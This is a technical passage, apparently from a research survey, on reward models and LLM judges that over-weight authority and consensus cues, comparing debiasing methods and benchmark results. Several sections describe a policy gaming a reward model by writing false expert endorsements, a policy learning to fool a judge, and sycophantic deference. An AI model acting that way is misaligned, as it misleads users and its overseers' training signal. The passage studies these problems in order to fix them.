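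If the cues in the bias-present environment were balanced, the best weight on them would be zero for both ordinary training and IRM, and the balance would explain IRM's good result. If they were not balanced, there is no theoretical reason to expect IRM to ignore them, and the result must have another cause, such as a general restraint on confident answers. The experiment therefore does not compare IRM with balancing. A fair test would give IRM two or more environments where the reliability of consensus cues differs, say 60% and 90%, and give EIT a balanced version of the same questions.

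### When the experts are right

A model that has learned to resist false endorsements might also reject true ones. To check this, the researchers gave the 4B model authority cues that always supported the correct option.

| | Untrained | After EIT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cue | 77.33% | 76.67% |
| Accuracy with a correct authority cue | 84.67% | 89.33% |
| Gain from the cue (points) | 7.34 | 12.67 |

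They took the larger gain as evidence that EIT teaches a model to verify endorsements instead of rejecting them all. The gain does rule out blanket rejection, but it also conflicts with the definition of epistemic independence. If the policy's answers did not depend on the cue, adding one would produce no gain. A rise from 7.34 to 12.67 points means that correct endorsements influenced the model more after training than before.

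Verification could explain such a result. An endorsement might draw the model's attention to an option that it then checks properly, so that good endorsements help and bad ones are rejected. This skill is desirable in a policy that answers exam questions, but the model still depends on the endorsement, because without it the model would have answered some of these questions wrongly. A reward model that behaved the same way would score a correct answer higher with an expert's name attached than without one.

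Verification should also make wrong endorsements less harmful, but on the main test set the 4B model lost more accuracy to them after training than before. The gain from correct authority cues also fell on that set, from 5.5 points to 3.5, whereas it grew in the true-authority experiment. That experiment was probably small, because all four accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 150. With 150 questions, the gain would have grown from 11 extra correct answers to 19, and a difference of eight answers could easily reverse in another sample.

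*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that a different method, training a model to give the same answer with and without a cue, reduces the influence of correct and incorrect cues alike. *Treat Bias as Noise* says EIT aims to teach models that cues are "unreliable", rather than teaching them to follow or reject cues. This is a weaker requirement than independence, because a model can treat a source as unreliable and still give it some weight.

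The researchers acknowledge that they tested EIT only on English-language benchmarks and particular kinds of bias, and that other languages, cultures and cues would need separate tests. They leave open-ended writing to future work. Open-ended writing is the harder case for a reward model because EIT's reward requires an answer key to determine whether each cue is right, and essays seldom come with one.

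## Enforcing invariance on paired examples in reward models

A developer can take an answer, make a second version that differs only in its endorsement, and train the reward model to score the two alike. The developer doesn't need to know whether the answer is correct, because the endorsement should not affect the score either way.

### Counterfactual invariance

Let $y(a)$ be the version of an answer that carries endorsement $a$, with everything else unchanged. "No endorsement" counts as one of the possible values of $a$. A reward model is counterfactually invariant to endorsements if, for every prompt and answer and any two endorsements $a$ and $a'$,

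$$r(x, y(a)) = r(x, y(a'))$$

Veitch and co-authors introduced the idea in 2021. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the invariance a robust reward model should have. Under this invariance, an appeal to authority has zero effect on the score, which is the strictest of the three meanings of "ignore". Consistency training applies the same principle to policies.

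The simplest way to enforce it is to add the squared difference between the two scores to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y(a)) - r(x,y(a'))\big)^2\big]$$

In the running example, reversing the endorsement changes the score $uc + va$ by $2v$, so the penalty is $4\mu v^2$. With $\mu = 1$, the best weight on the endorsement falls from 1.73 to about 0.03, while the weight on content stays close to 1.10. IRMv1 favoured the content score over the ERM score only when its penalty weight was above about 62.

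IRM requires the label to be equally probable in every environment, given the representation. Counterfactual invariance compares the scores of two versions of one example and involves neither labels nor environments. Neither requirement implies the other. A score that uses the writer's credentials can satisfy IRM, but it changes when someone edits the credentials. If content were 70% reliable at one site and 80% at another, a score based on content alone would violate IRM's constraint but still be invariant to endorsements.

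Paired training therefore avoids several of IRM's conditions. The cue's reliability does not have to vary, and the developer does not need more sources than kinds of cue. But someone has to identify the cue and edit it without changing anything else, which can be hard. For example, deleting a reference to a clinical trial may also delete the result that the answer took from it.

### Authority cues in seven reward models

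The most direct evidence on authority cues in reward models comes from JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. It tests seven reward models and 11 judges on 12 kinds of cue.

The researchers drew 500 pairs of answers per cue from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large set of human preferences. For authority cues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash weakened or removed appeals to authority in the better answer of each pair and added them to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. In the paper's illustration, the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 gains a citation to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped every pair where its choice differed from the original human preference, leaving 380 authority pairs. Two PhD students checked 12 of them and found that all contained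 the cue and that the better answer was still better.

To test consensus cues, the researchers left the answers unchanged and added a statement that most people prefer the worse one. They could not run this test on the reward models, because those models score each answer separately.

The benchmark's measure is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong once the cue is present:

| Model | Authority cue | Consensus cue | All applicable cues |
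|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward models** | | | |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | – | 11.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | – | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 6.3% | – | 23.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 6.6% | – | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 9.8% | – | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 11.7% | – | 26.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 12.4% | – | 23.0% |
| **General models used as judges** | | | |
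| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 19.5% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 28.2% | 43.6% | 35.2% |
| **Models fine-tuned as judges** | | | |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 21.6% | 18.6% | 23.9% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 28.9% | 40.8% | 31.6% |
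| Auto-J-13B | 42.4% | 31.6% | 38.5% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 62.5% | 25.2% | 42.4% |

On average across the seven reward models, authority cues reversed 7.7% of correct choices, fewer than any other cue. Attractive formatting reversed 36%. The four models fine-tuned as judges were far more vulnerable to authority cues than any reward model, so results for such judges are a poor guide to reward models.

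The figures for the best reward models may reflect little bias. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 3.5% is about 11 choices, and rewriting two answers is bound to change some close decisions whatever the cue. Across all nine cues that apply to reward models, the rewrites turned 288 of the Llama version's correct choices wrong and 243 of its wrong choices right, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.056$). For GRM the counts were 552 and 220, a clear imbalance. A control set of rewrites with no added cue would have separated the effect of the cue from the effect of rewriting. Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral note, "software engineer", for this purpose in their tests of judges.

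The authority test could also miss a bias against citations, which Lukassen and colleagues found in some current judges. The cue always supports the worse answer, so a reward model that marked down every citation would score very well.

Counting reversed choices is also a coarse measure for a model whose scores train a policy, because it misses score changes that don't reverse the choice. The researchers reported scores only as averages over all nine cues. The mean gap between the better and the worse answer shrank from 4.36 to 4.01 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and from 3.77 to 2.06 for GRM, but it is unknown how much of this was caused by authority cues.

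### Training with cues only on wrong answers

The same researchers also trained new reward models to resist the cues. They started from existing preference pairs and had GPT-4o write additional rejected answers, each containing subtle errors and a prominent cue such as an appeal to authority. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material. The reward model had to score the preferred answer $y_w$ above the original rejected answer $y_l$ and all the new ones $\tilde y_i$ at once:

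$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,y_w)/\tau} + e^{r(x,y_l)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{r(x,\tilde y_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring rejected answers. With no new answers and $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The comparison models learned from the original pairs alone, or from those pairs plus OffsetBias, an older dataset whose rejected answers look good but contain serious errors. Both used a hinge loss, which penalises gaps between the two scores that fall below a set minimum. The paper reports results for all nine cues together and gives no separate figure for authority after training.

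| Base model and training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, cues added | Correct choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original pairs | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with cued wrong answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original pairs | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with OffsetBias | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% |
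| Llama-3.1-8B, with cued wrong answers | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Most of the gain came from the data. The Qwen model reversed 14.4% of its correct choices when trained with the hinge loss and the new answers, compared with 30.4% when trained with the new loss and only the original pairs. Performance on general benchmarks changed little, although both models lost a few points on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons.

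However, the retrained models were 5.0 and 6.5 points *more* accurate once the cues were added. A model that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with and without them. The rewritten pairs do not seem to be easier, since the two most robust existing reward models were 1.5 and 2.3 points less accurate on them than on the originals. The retrained models probably learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer.

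The training data encourage the model to penalise endorsements rather than ignore them. The method never compares the same answer with and without a cue. If deliberately added endorsements appear only in rejected answers, the loss keeps falling as the model marks endorsements down further, so training favours a rule closer to $1.10c - 2a$ than to $1.10c$. The authority test could not expose this problem because, like the training data, it puts the cue on the worse answer. Adding a cued version of each preferred answer, and requiring it to score the same as the original, would remove the incentive.

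Judges trained by reinforcement learning on similar data showed the same pattern. A Qwen2.5-7B judge trained this way reversed 10.8% of its correct choices, down from 26.9%. The same training without cued data lowered the share to 20.7%. The judge trained with cued data was 72.1% accurate on the original pairs and 77.4% accurate with the cues.

### Penalties on measured cues

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) measure cues in existing answers instead of editing them. They considered IRM and group DRO but noted that labels for spurious attributes are hard to obtain for preference data. Their method, PRISM, starts from a group of operations that should not affect the reward, such as lengthening an answer or changing its tone. A group-invariant kernel averages the similarity of two answers over every version of each that these operations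 can produce, so its value does not depend on which versions a developer starts with.

Nobody can compute that average for real text, so the practical version uses measured features $\Phi_j$. Ye and colleagues calculated length and variety of vocabulary by rule and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Helpfulness is a strange choice of shortcut, as it is a large part of what a reward model should measure. The kernel and the loss are then

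$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w) - \Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. $K$ is near 1 when both answers have the same length, tone and so on, and near 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting it demands a larger gap in score on well-matched pairs, where the shortcuts cannot explain the preference. With $\lambda_1$ never above 0.1, this strengthens the correction from any one pair by about a tenth at most. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a measured feature across a batch of answers.

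For endorsements, that second term would be a mistake. In the running example, correct answers receive more endorsements, so the ideal score $1.10c$ has a correlation of 0.35 with the endorsement even though the score does not depend on it. To bring the correlation to zero, the model would have to subtract about $0.38a$, which would penalise endorsed answers. Counterfactual invariance does not require this. A correlation penalty would suit this example only if the developer computed it separately for correct and incorrect answers, which again requires the answer key.

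PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, while a Bradley-Terry model with a similar base scored 84.7%. On the harder RM-Bench, PRISM scored 71.0% and the best competitor scored 70.1%. PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Ye and colleagues did not test authority or consensus cues.

A 2025 paper on causal rewards by a different Wang and co-authors uses another penalty, which limits statistical differences between groups of answers that differ in a cue. It too targets features such as length and sycophancy. No published study appears to have tested IRM, a group-invariant kernel or a similar penalty on authority cues in a reward model.

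### Cues that nobody listed

Edited pairs and measured features are limited to the cues someone thought of. The results above are consistent with this. The OffsetBias data, which target no particular cue, cut the share of reversed choices by less than four points, while data built around the benchmark's own list of cues cut it by more than 20. The training and test sets shared that list, so the larger gain does not show whether the training would help with other cues.

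Several methods therefore try to do without a list. RRM, which Liu and co-authors published in 2025, borrows answers from other prompts. An answer to the actual prompt has to beat a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers have to tie. If one borrowed answer cites a professor and the other does not, the tie pushes the effect of the citation towards zero. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, adapted RRM to the Bradley-Terry model by penalising the squared difference in score between tied answers:

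$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \big(r(x, y') - r(x, y'')\big)^2$$

A large network could satisfy the invariance constraint by ignoring citations in irrelevant answers and still rewarding them in relevant ones. Crome, by Srivastava and co-authors (2025), instead generates training pairs by changing qualities that ought to matter, which should make the model rely on those qualities more.

Lu and colleagues propose a third approach, CARP, which scores how well an answer reflects its prompt. They collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from features of the answer. What the four answers share is mostly the prompt's intent, while quirks of style should average out. The decoder's squared error $s$ is then low for answers that stay close to the prompt. The reward model learns from

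$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

which has the effect of subtracting $k s$ from the reward an ordinary model would learn. The decoder preferred an original answer to a longer or more sycophantic rewrite 87.7% of the time. It could not tell preferred answers from rejected ones (48.7%), so it measures something other than overall quality.

The theory behind CARP assumes that the cue is independent of the prompt, but authority cues often depend on it, since people cite physicians on medical questions and engineers on technical ones. An endorsement that repeats the terms of the question could lower the decoder's error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favour answers that are relevant but wrong, and a false claim with a well-chosen citation fits that description.

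CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the network's internal representation $h$ of the prompt and answer into two parts. The reward may depend only on the first, $z_c$, and the second, $z_n$, should hold everything irrelevant. The encoder that makes the split minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_2 \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda_3 \mathrm{KL}_n - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

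$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss computed from $z_c$. The two KL terms limit how much information each part carries, and the middle term requires the two parts together to contain enough information to reconstruct $h$ as $\hat h$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second predictor, which is trained to predict the preference from $z_n$. The encoder is trained against this predictor to remove any information from $z_n that would improve its predictions.

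This objective does not specify that endorsements are irrelevant. If endorsements are right 85% of the time, including them in $z_c$ improves the prediction of preferences, and the adversarial term removes them from $z_n$. Both effects push endorsements into $z_c$, the part that determines the reward.

Even so, CausalRM coped well with a planted cue. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, and to test answers at random. Compared with the same model trained on clean data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost only 1.7. Perhaps the limit on information in $z_c$ excluded a phrase that added little to the content. Yang and colleagues call the phrase sycophantic, although it is closer to a stock opening.

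*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) states when a list is unnecessary. It models each annotator's preferences as a linear function of some of an answer's hidden features. If one annotator responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and confident tone, only accuracy and clarity are common to both. Ng and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the common features if annotators vary enough. They also proved that the common features are the genuine ones if every annotator uses all the genuine features and no spurious feature influences every annotator.

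The second condition is the harder one to meet for authority cues. Ng and colleagues note that if all annotators consider a spurious factor, nobody could distinguish it from a true cause of quality. Deference to experts is common, so most annotators probably share it to some degree, at least on questions they cannot check.

Their experiments used a second version of the method, CARD, which is for known cues and keeps only the hidden features that are statistically independent of the cue. With endorsements, this could also discard content, for the same reason that PRISM's correlation penalty would go wrong. They tested CARD first on the phrase "Yes, you are right.", which agreed with a user's opinion, and then on a link in shoe reviews between positive sentiment and mentions of colour.

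| Method | Cues tested | Measure | Ordinary reward model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, as re-run by Lu and colleagues | none separately | RewardBench accuracy, 9B model | 83.2% | 85.9% |
| CARP | length, drifting off topic | RewardBench accuracy, 9B model | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| CausalRM | length, stock opening phrase | accuracy with the phrase added | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| CARD | agreement with the user | worst accuracy across test sets | 47% | 63% |
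| CARD | colour and size in reviews | worst accuracy across test sets | 31% | 60% |

RRM did slightly better than CARP on a smaller model, with 75.5% against 74.5%. In the agreement test, the statistical penalty from the paper on causal rewards reached 54%, which was between the results for the ordinary model and CARD.

None of these tests included an authority or consensus cue. The closest cues were phrases that agree with the user, but they name no outside source and always use the same words. A model can learn to ignore a fixed phrase much more easily than thousands of differently worded references to experts and institutions.

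### When one version deserves more trust

The squared penalty on paired scores is symmetric, so a model can satisfy it by changing either score. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that a symmetric penalty is a mistake when the training signal is more trustworthy for one version in the pair than for the other. They train policies on different wordings of the same task. For example, a program can check the answer to a multiple-choice question, but an open-ended version needs a judge that the policy may learn to fool.

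They start from V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalises differences in average loss between environments. For two versions with losses $R_1$ and $R_2$, the objective is

$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{(R_1 - R_2)^2}{4}$$

The objective's derivative with respect to $R_1$ is $\tfrac12\big(1 - \lambda(R_2 - R_1)\big)$. If the checkable version has a loss of 0.1 and the open-ended one 0.5, the derivative is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. The policy can then lower the objective by getting worse at the version it handles well.

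Their remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), treats the checkable version as a fixed target:

$$\Omega = \sum_{c \neq \text{anchor}} \big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}]\big)^2$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", makes training treat the anchor's loss as a constant, so the penalty acts only on the other versions. If the policy does worse on an open-ended version, the penalty pushes it to improve there. If the judge's rewards for that version are suspiciously high, the penalty pushes them down towards the anchor's level. The prompt groups cover harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school mathematics. The reported gains are 12.71% in accuracy on groups like those in training and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

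Wang and colleagues did not apply AIR to reward models or endorsements, but the argument also applies there. In the earlier example, a correct answer scores 1.2 and a wrong one scores 0.2, or 1.7 with an invented citation. If a symmetric penalty moved both versions of the wrong answer equally until their scores matched, both would score 0.95. The reward model would then be invariant to the citation, but the correct answer's chance of winning would be 56%, down from 73% when neither answer has a citation. Using the version without the citation as an anchor would lower the 1.7 to 0.2 and keep the chance at 73%.

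In practice the anchor would move somewhat, since both scores come from the same network and an update to one also affects the other. The Bradley-Terry loss would counteract the rise to 0.95 wherever the training data included the plain version of the wrong answer. An asymmetric penalty matters most when the data contain few such comparisons, or when $\mu$ is large.

The developer has to decide in advance which version's label to trust. If the citation is invented, the plain version is the clear choice. But if a competent mathematician has checked a proof that the annotator could not follow, the label given with the endorsement may be more reliable, and anchoring to the plain version would then preserve the annotator's mistake.

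## Is an authority appeal a spurious feature at all?

IRM, balanced data and paired training are all meant to stop a reward model from relying on endorsements. That may be the wrong goal if endorsements are evidence about which answers are correct, as when a mathematician has checked a proof. It may also be impossible if endorsements influenced the training labels.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that such a correlation can still be useful. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness could help predict the tides without affecting them. Similarly, a professor's agreement may indicate that an answer is correct, even though writing "a professor agrees" under the answer cannot make it so.

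Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers seldom rely on the causal definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use, or does harm. An endorsement can be spurious by some of these criteria and not by others. Humans would use it, since they rely on expert opinion all the time, but whether it works on new data depends on who writes the endorsements after deployment.

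### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose the content of an answer leaves it 60% likely to be correct, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. An independent endorser who is right 80% of the time then says that it is correct:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 6$$

Odds of 6 to 1 equal a probability of about 86%. If the endorser had called the answer wrong, the probability would have dropped to 27%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. Accuracy is the share of answers the model judges correctly when it calls an answer right if its probability is above 50% and wrong otherwise.

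| Probability from content | After a favourable endorsement | After an unfavourable one | Accuracy without the endorser | Accuracy with the endorser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85.7% | 27.3% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 92.3% | 42.9% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, ignoring the endorser lowers accuracy by 20 points. This loss disappears once content is as reliable as the endorser, because adding a single endorsement then can't improve on judging by content alone.

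Reward models also rank answers, so a change in probability matters even when it doesn't change a verdict. Suppose two answers are each 90% likely to be correct based on their content, and the endorser approves of only one. Their probabilities become 97% and 69%, but a model that ignores the endorser has to pick between them at random. Endorsements lose all their value only when content alone settles whether an answer is correct, so a reward model that judges content better has less to gain from them. The EIT paper implicitly treats endorsements as evidence, because it counts a larger gain from correct ones as a success.

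### How much weight an expert deserves

Real endorsers don't come with a known reliability of 80%. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats the argument from expert opinion as a default. If an expert asserts a claim within their field, a listener may provisionally accept it, but has to give it up if a critical question goes unanswered. There are six basic questions, in paraphrase:

- Is the source credible as an expert?
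- Does the claim belong to the expert's own field?
- What exactly did the expert assert, and does it imply the claim?
- Is the expert personally trustworthy?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the assertion rest on evidence?

Most authority cues give enough information to answer only a few of these questions. The one-line endorsements that Mammen and colleagues added to medical questions gave the endorser's rank in a relevant field, but no name, reasons or second opinion. "Studies show" gives even less. Walton describes failure to name the expert as one of the most common problems in everyday appeals to expertise.

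*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models the argument as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that includes the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In this model, doubt about the expert reduces the weight of an endorsement by degrees. For example, suppose a sincere endorser is right 80% of the time, an insincere one is right half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the endorser is sincere. Overall reliability is then 65%, and the endorsement raises the probability that an answer is correct from 60% to 74%, compared with 86% if the endorser were certain to be sincere. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing they found an expert-backed claim broadly matched the network's predictions. So a rater who defers to an expert may be reasoning well.

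How strongly a consensus cue such as "90% of people believe this" supports an answer depends heavily on whether people formed their opinions independently, which the cue alone doesn't show. Suppose an answer starts with a 60% chance of being correct, nine people out of ten endorse it, and each person is right 60% of the time. If all ten judged independently, the net majority of eight multiplies the odds by $1.5^8 \approx 26$, and the answer is 97% likely to be correct. If the nine repeated one person's opinion, that opinion and the dissenter's cancel out, and the probability stays at 60%.

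Mizrahi (2016), in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are still Weak*, maintains that an expert's say-so does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. According to Walton, Mizrahi had earlier cited evidence that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduces the argument to its simplest form and overlooks that it holds only by default and that listeners can question it. This reply doesn't help a reward model much, because the model has to output a numerical score. If experts were right 55% of the time, an endorsement would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 60% to only 65%. Experts' actual accuracy presumably varies a lot, and physicians answering standard exam questions should do far better than economists forecasting a recession.

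On the evidential view, a model is at fault when it gives an endorsement the wrong weight. *BASIL* (2025) applies this standard to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. It uses Bayes' rule to separate belief change justified by new information from sycophantic change, and proposes two fine-tuning methods that reward rational updating. By contrast, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) defines authority bias with the sentence "Authoritative references may sway LLM judgments." On that definition, a judge that gave every reference the weight it deserved would still count as biased.

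*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that four frontier models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated track record improved. The paper argues that whether a model was justified in changing its answer depends on the evidence it had at the time, since even good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. A benchmark that attaches credible endorsements only to wrong answers therefore penalises some reasonable behaviour.

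The same study suggests that models that resist suggestions in general also reject useful corrections. Half of the suggestions in the test were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions that warned only about the user's opinions also made models less willing to follow trustworthy sources. Across the frontier models, the drop in following the user and the drop in following trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87.

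### Endorsements that cost nothing to write

The case for weighing endorsements holds only if somebody competent gave them. But any person can type "a physician confirms this", a policy in training can generate it, and a reward model that sees only the text cannot check whether it is true.

Suppose genuine experts endorse 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so an endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, as before. A policy then starts adding false endorsements to answers that have none:

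| Unendorsed answers that receive a false endorsement | Factor for an endorsement | Probability for an endorsed 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 86% |
| 10% | 2.4 | 78% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 66% |
| All | 1.0 | 60% |
| 50% of wrong answers, no correct ones | 0.7 | 52% |

The last row describes a policy that cites experts mainly when it has no good argument, so an endorsement is weak evidence against the answer. A reward model trained on the honest data would still add $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points for each endorsement, which gives the policy an incentive to write them.

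*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about people. If a chatbot produces examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the process the user wants to understand, the examples will mislead even a perfectly rational user who takes them for independent evidence. An endorsement that a policy writes to support its own answer has the same defect, because the policy would have written it whether or not the answer was right.

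Models do not seem to allow enough for how easily a user can invent a report of what a source said. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the most persuasive sources included a lookup tool that the model itself had called. But most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user merely reported that the tool had returned the answer.

This reply shows only that an endorsement's value depends on its source, so endorsements may still be useful. A developer could verify endorsements and pass them to the reward model through a separate input that the policy cannot write to. Endorsements in the answer's text could then have no effect on the score, and the reward model could still use what real experts know.

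### When the endorsement causes the label

So far, the label $Y$ has recorded whether an answer is correct. Preference data record which answer a rater chose, and the rater may have chosen it because it cited an authority. The two cases have different causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{Label records correctness:}\qquad \text{content} \longrightarrow Y \longrightarrow \text{endorsement}$$

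$$\text{Label records approval:}\qquad \text{content} \longrightarrow Y \longleftarrow \text{endorsement}$$

In the first graph, an expert checks the answer and then endorses it, so the endorsement is an effect of $Y$. In the second, the rater reads the endorsement before choosing, so the endorsement is a cause of $Y$. This holds even if the expert checked the answer and its content influenced the endorsement. The invariance principle applies to the full set of direct causes of $Y$, which includes the endorsement in the second graph.

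For example, suppose that raters at every site approve an answer with log-odds $1.10c + 0.80a$, where $c$ and $a$ are the content signal and the endorsement from the running example. The endorsement agrees with the content signal for 80% of answers at one site and 30% at another. When both signals are favourable, raters approve 87% of answers at either site. Among all answers with favourable content, however, they approve 81% at the first site and 66% at the second. A representation that contains only content therefore violates the IRM constraint, while one that also includes the endorsement satisfies it.

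Relying on authority appeals is correct by IRM's own standard, because raters defer to authority in every training environment. The designer wanted the reward model to favour true answers but trained it on labels that record which answers raters approved of.

IRM could detect the deference if groups of raters differed in how much they defer, which the method of Ng and colleagues also requires. Suppose a second group gives endorsements no weight, and endorsements are favourable half the time whatever the content. Raters would then approve 72% of answers with favourable content in one group and 75% in the other, so content alone would nearly satisfy the constraint.

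### Evidence that raters defer

Chen and co-authors ran an early experiment on this question in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They added fake references to answers in a pair, as Choi, Kwon and colleagues describe in *Belief in Authority* (2026). Human and model judges were both vulnerable to manipulations of this general kind.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by models with web search. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The researchers then added the counts of supporting and irrelevant citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. On the study's normalised scale, one more unit of either kind was associated with about a third higher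 odds of winning, so voters apparently gave citations credit without checking them. This is a correlation, however, and voters may have preferred heavily cited answers for other reasons.

*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers rating scientific answers clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, controlling for answer length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points, whereas the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

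In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by raters with PhDs, each standard deviation increase in mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list took 10.1 points off the chance of winning. Raters in both datasets had access to the cited sources, which probably helped them judge the citations.

Four open models that judged the same answers showed no comparable penalty for mismatches. But their preference for an answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points when Hou and colleagues shuffled the words in its references' titles or changed their publication years. Incorrect past years lowered preference more than impossible future years for every model, so the models were probably not checking whether a reference could be real. Giving each reference another reference's web address lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points.

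In *Belief in Authority*, the authority cue was another evaluator's title. Choi and colleagues had two copies of a model discuss which of two texts was better, one as "General Public" and the other under one of nine titles. With DeepSeek-R1, the "General Public" copy agreed with an "Expert" on 82.5% of 80 pairs at the start and 92.5% after four turns, though some of this rise may be due to the expert's arguments. With GPT-4o, agreement rose by an average of 7.9 points for three expert titles and 1.6 points for three titles of formal office, such as "Judge". This suggests the title matters, although the difference is only about five pairs out of 80. The tasks had no right answer, so nobody could have corrected the resulting labels against an answer key.

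Deference to citations varies between groups of raters, which is encouraging for IRM. The general public in Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, while the researchers in SciArena slightly disfavoured them. But the two groups also asked different questions and saw different answers, and a developer would have to account for this before using such groups as environments.

### How training amplifies a bias in the labels

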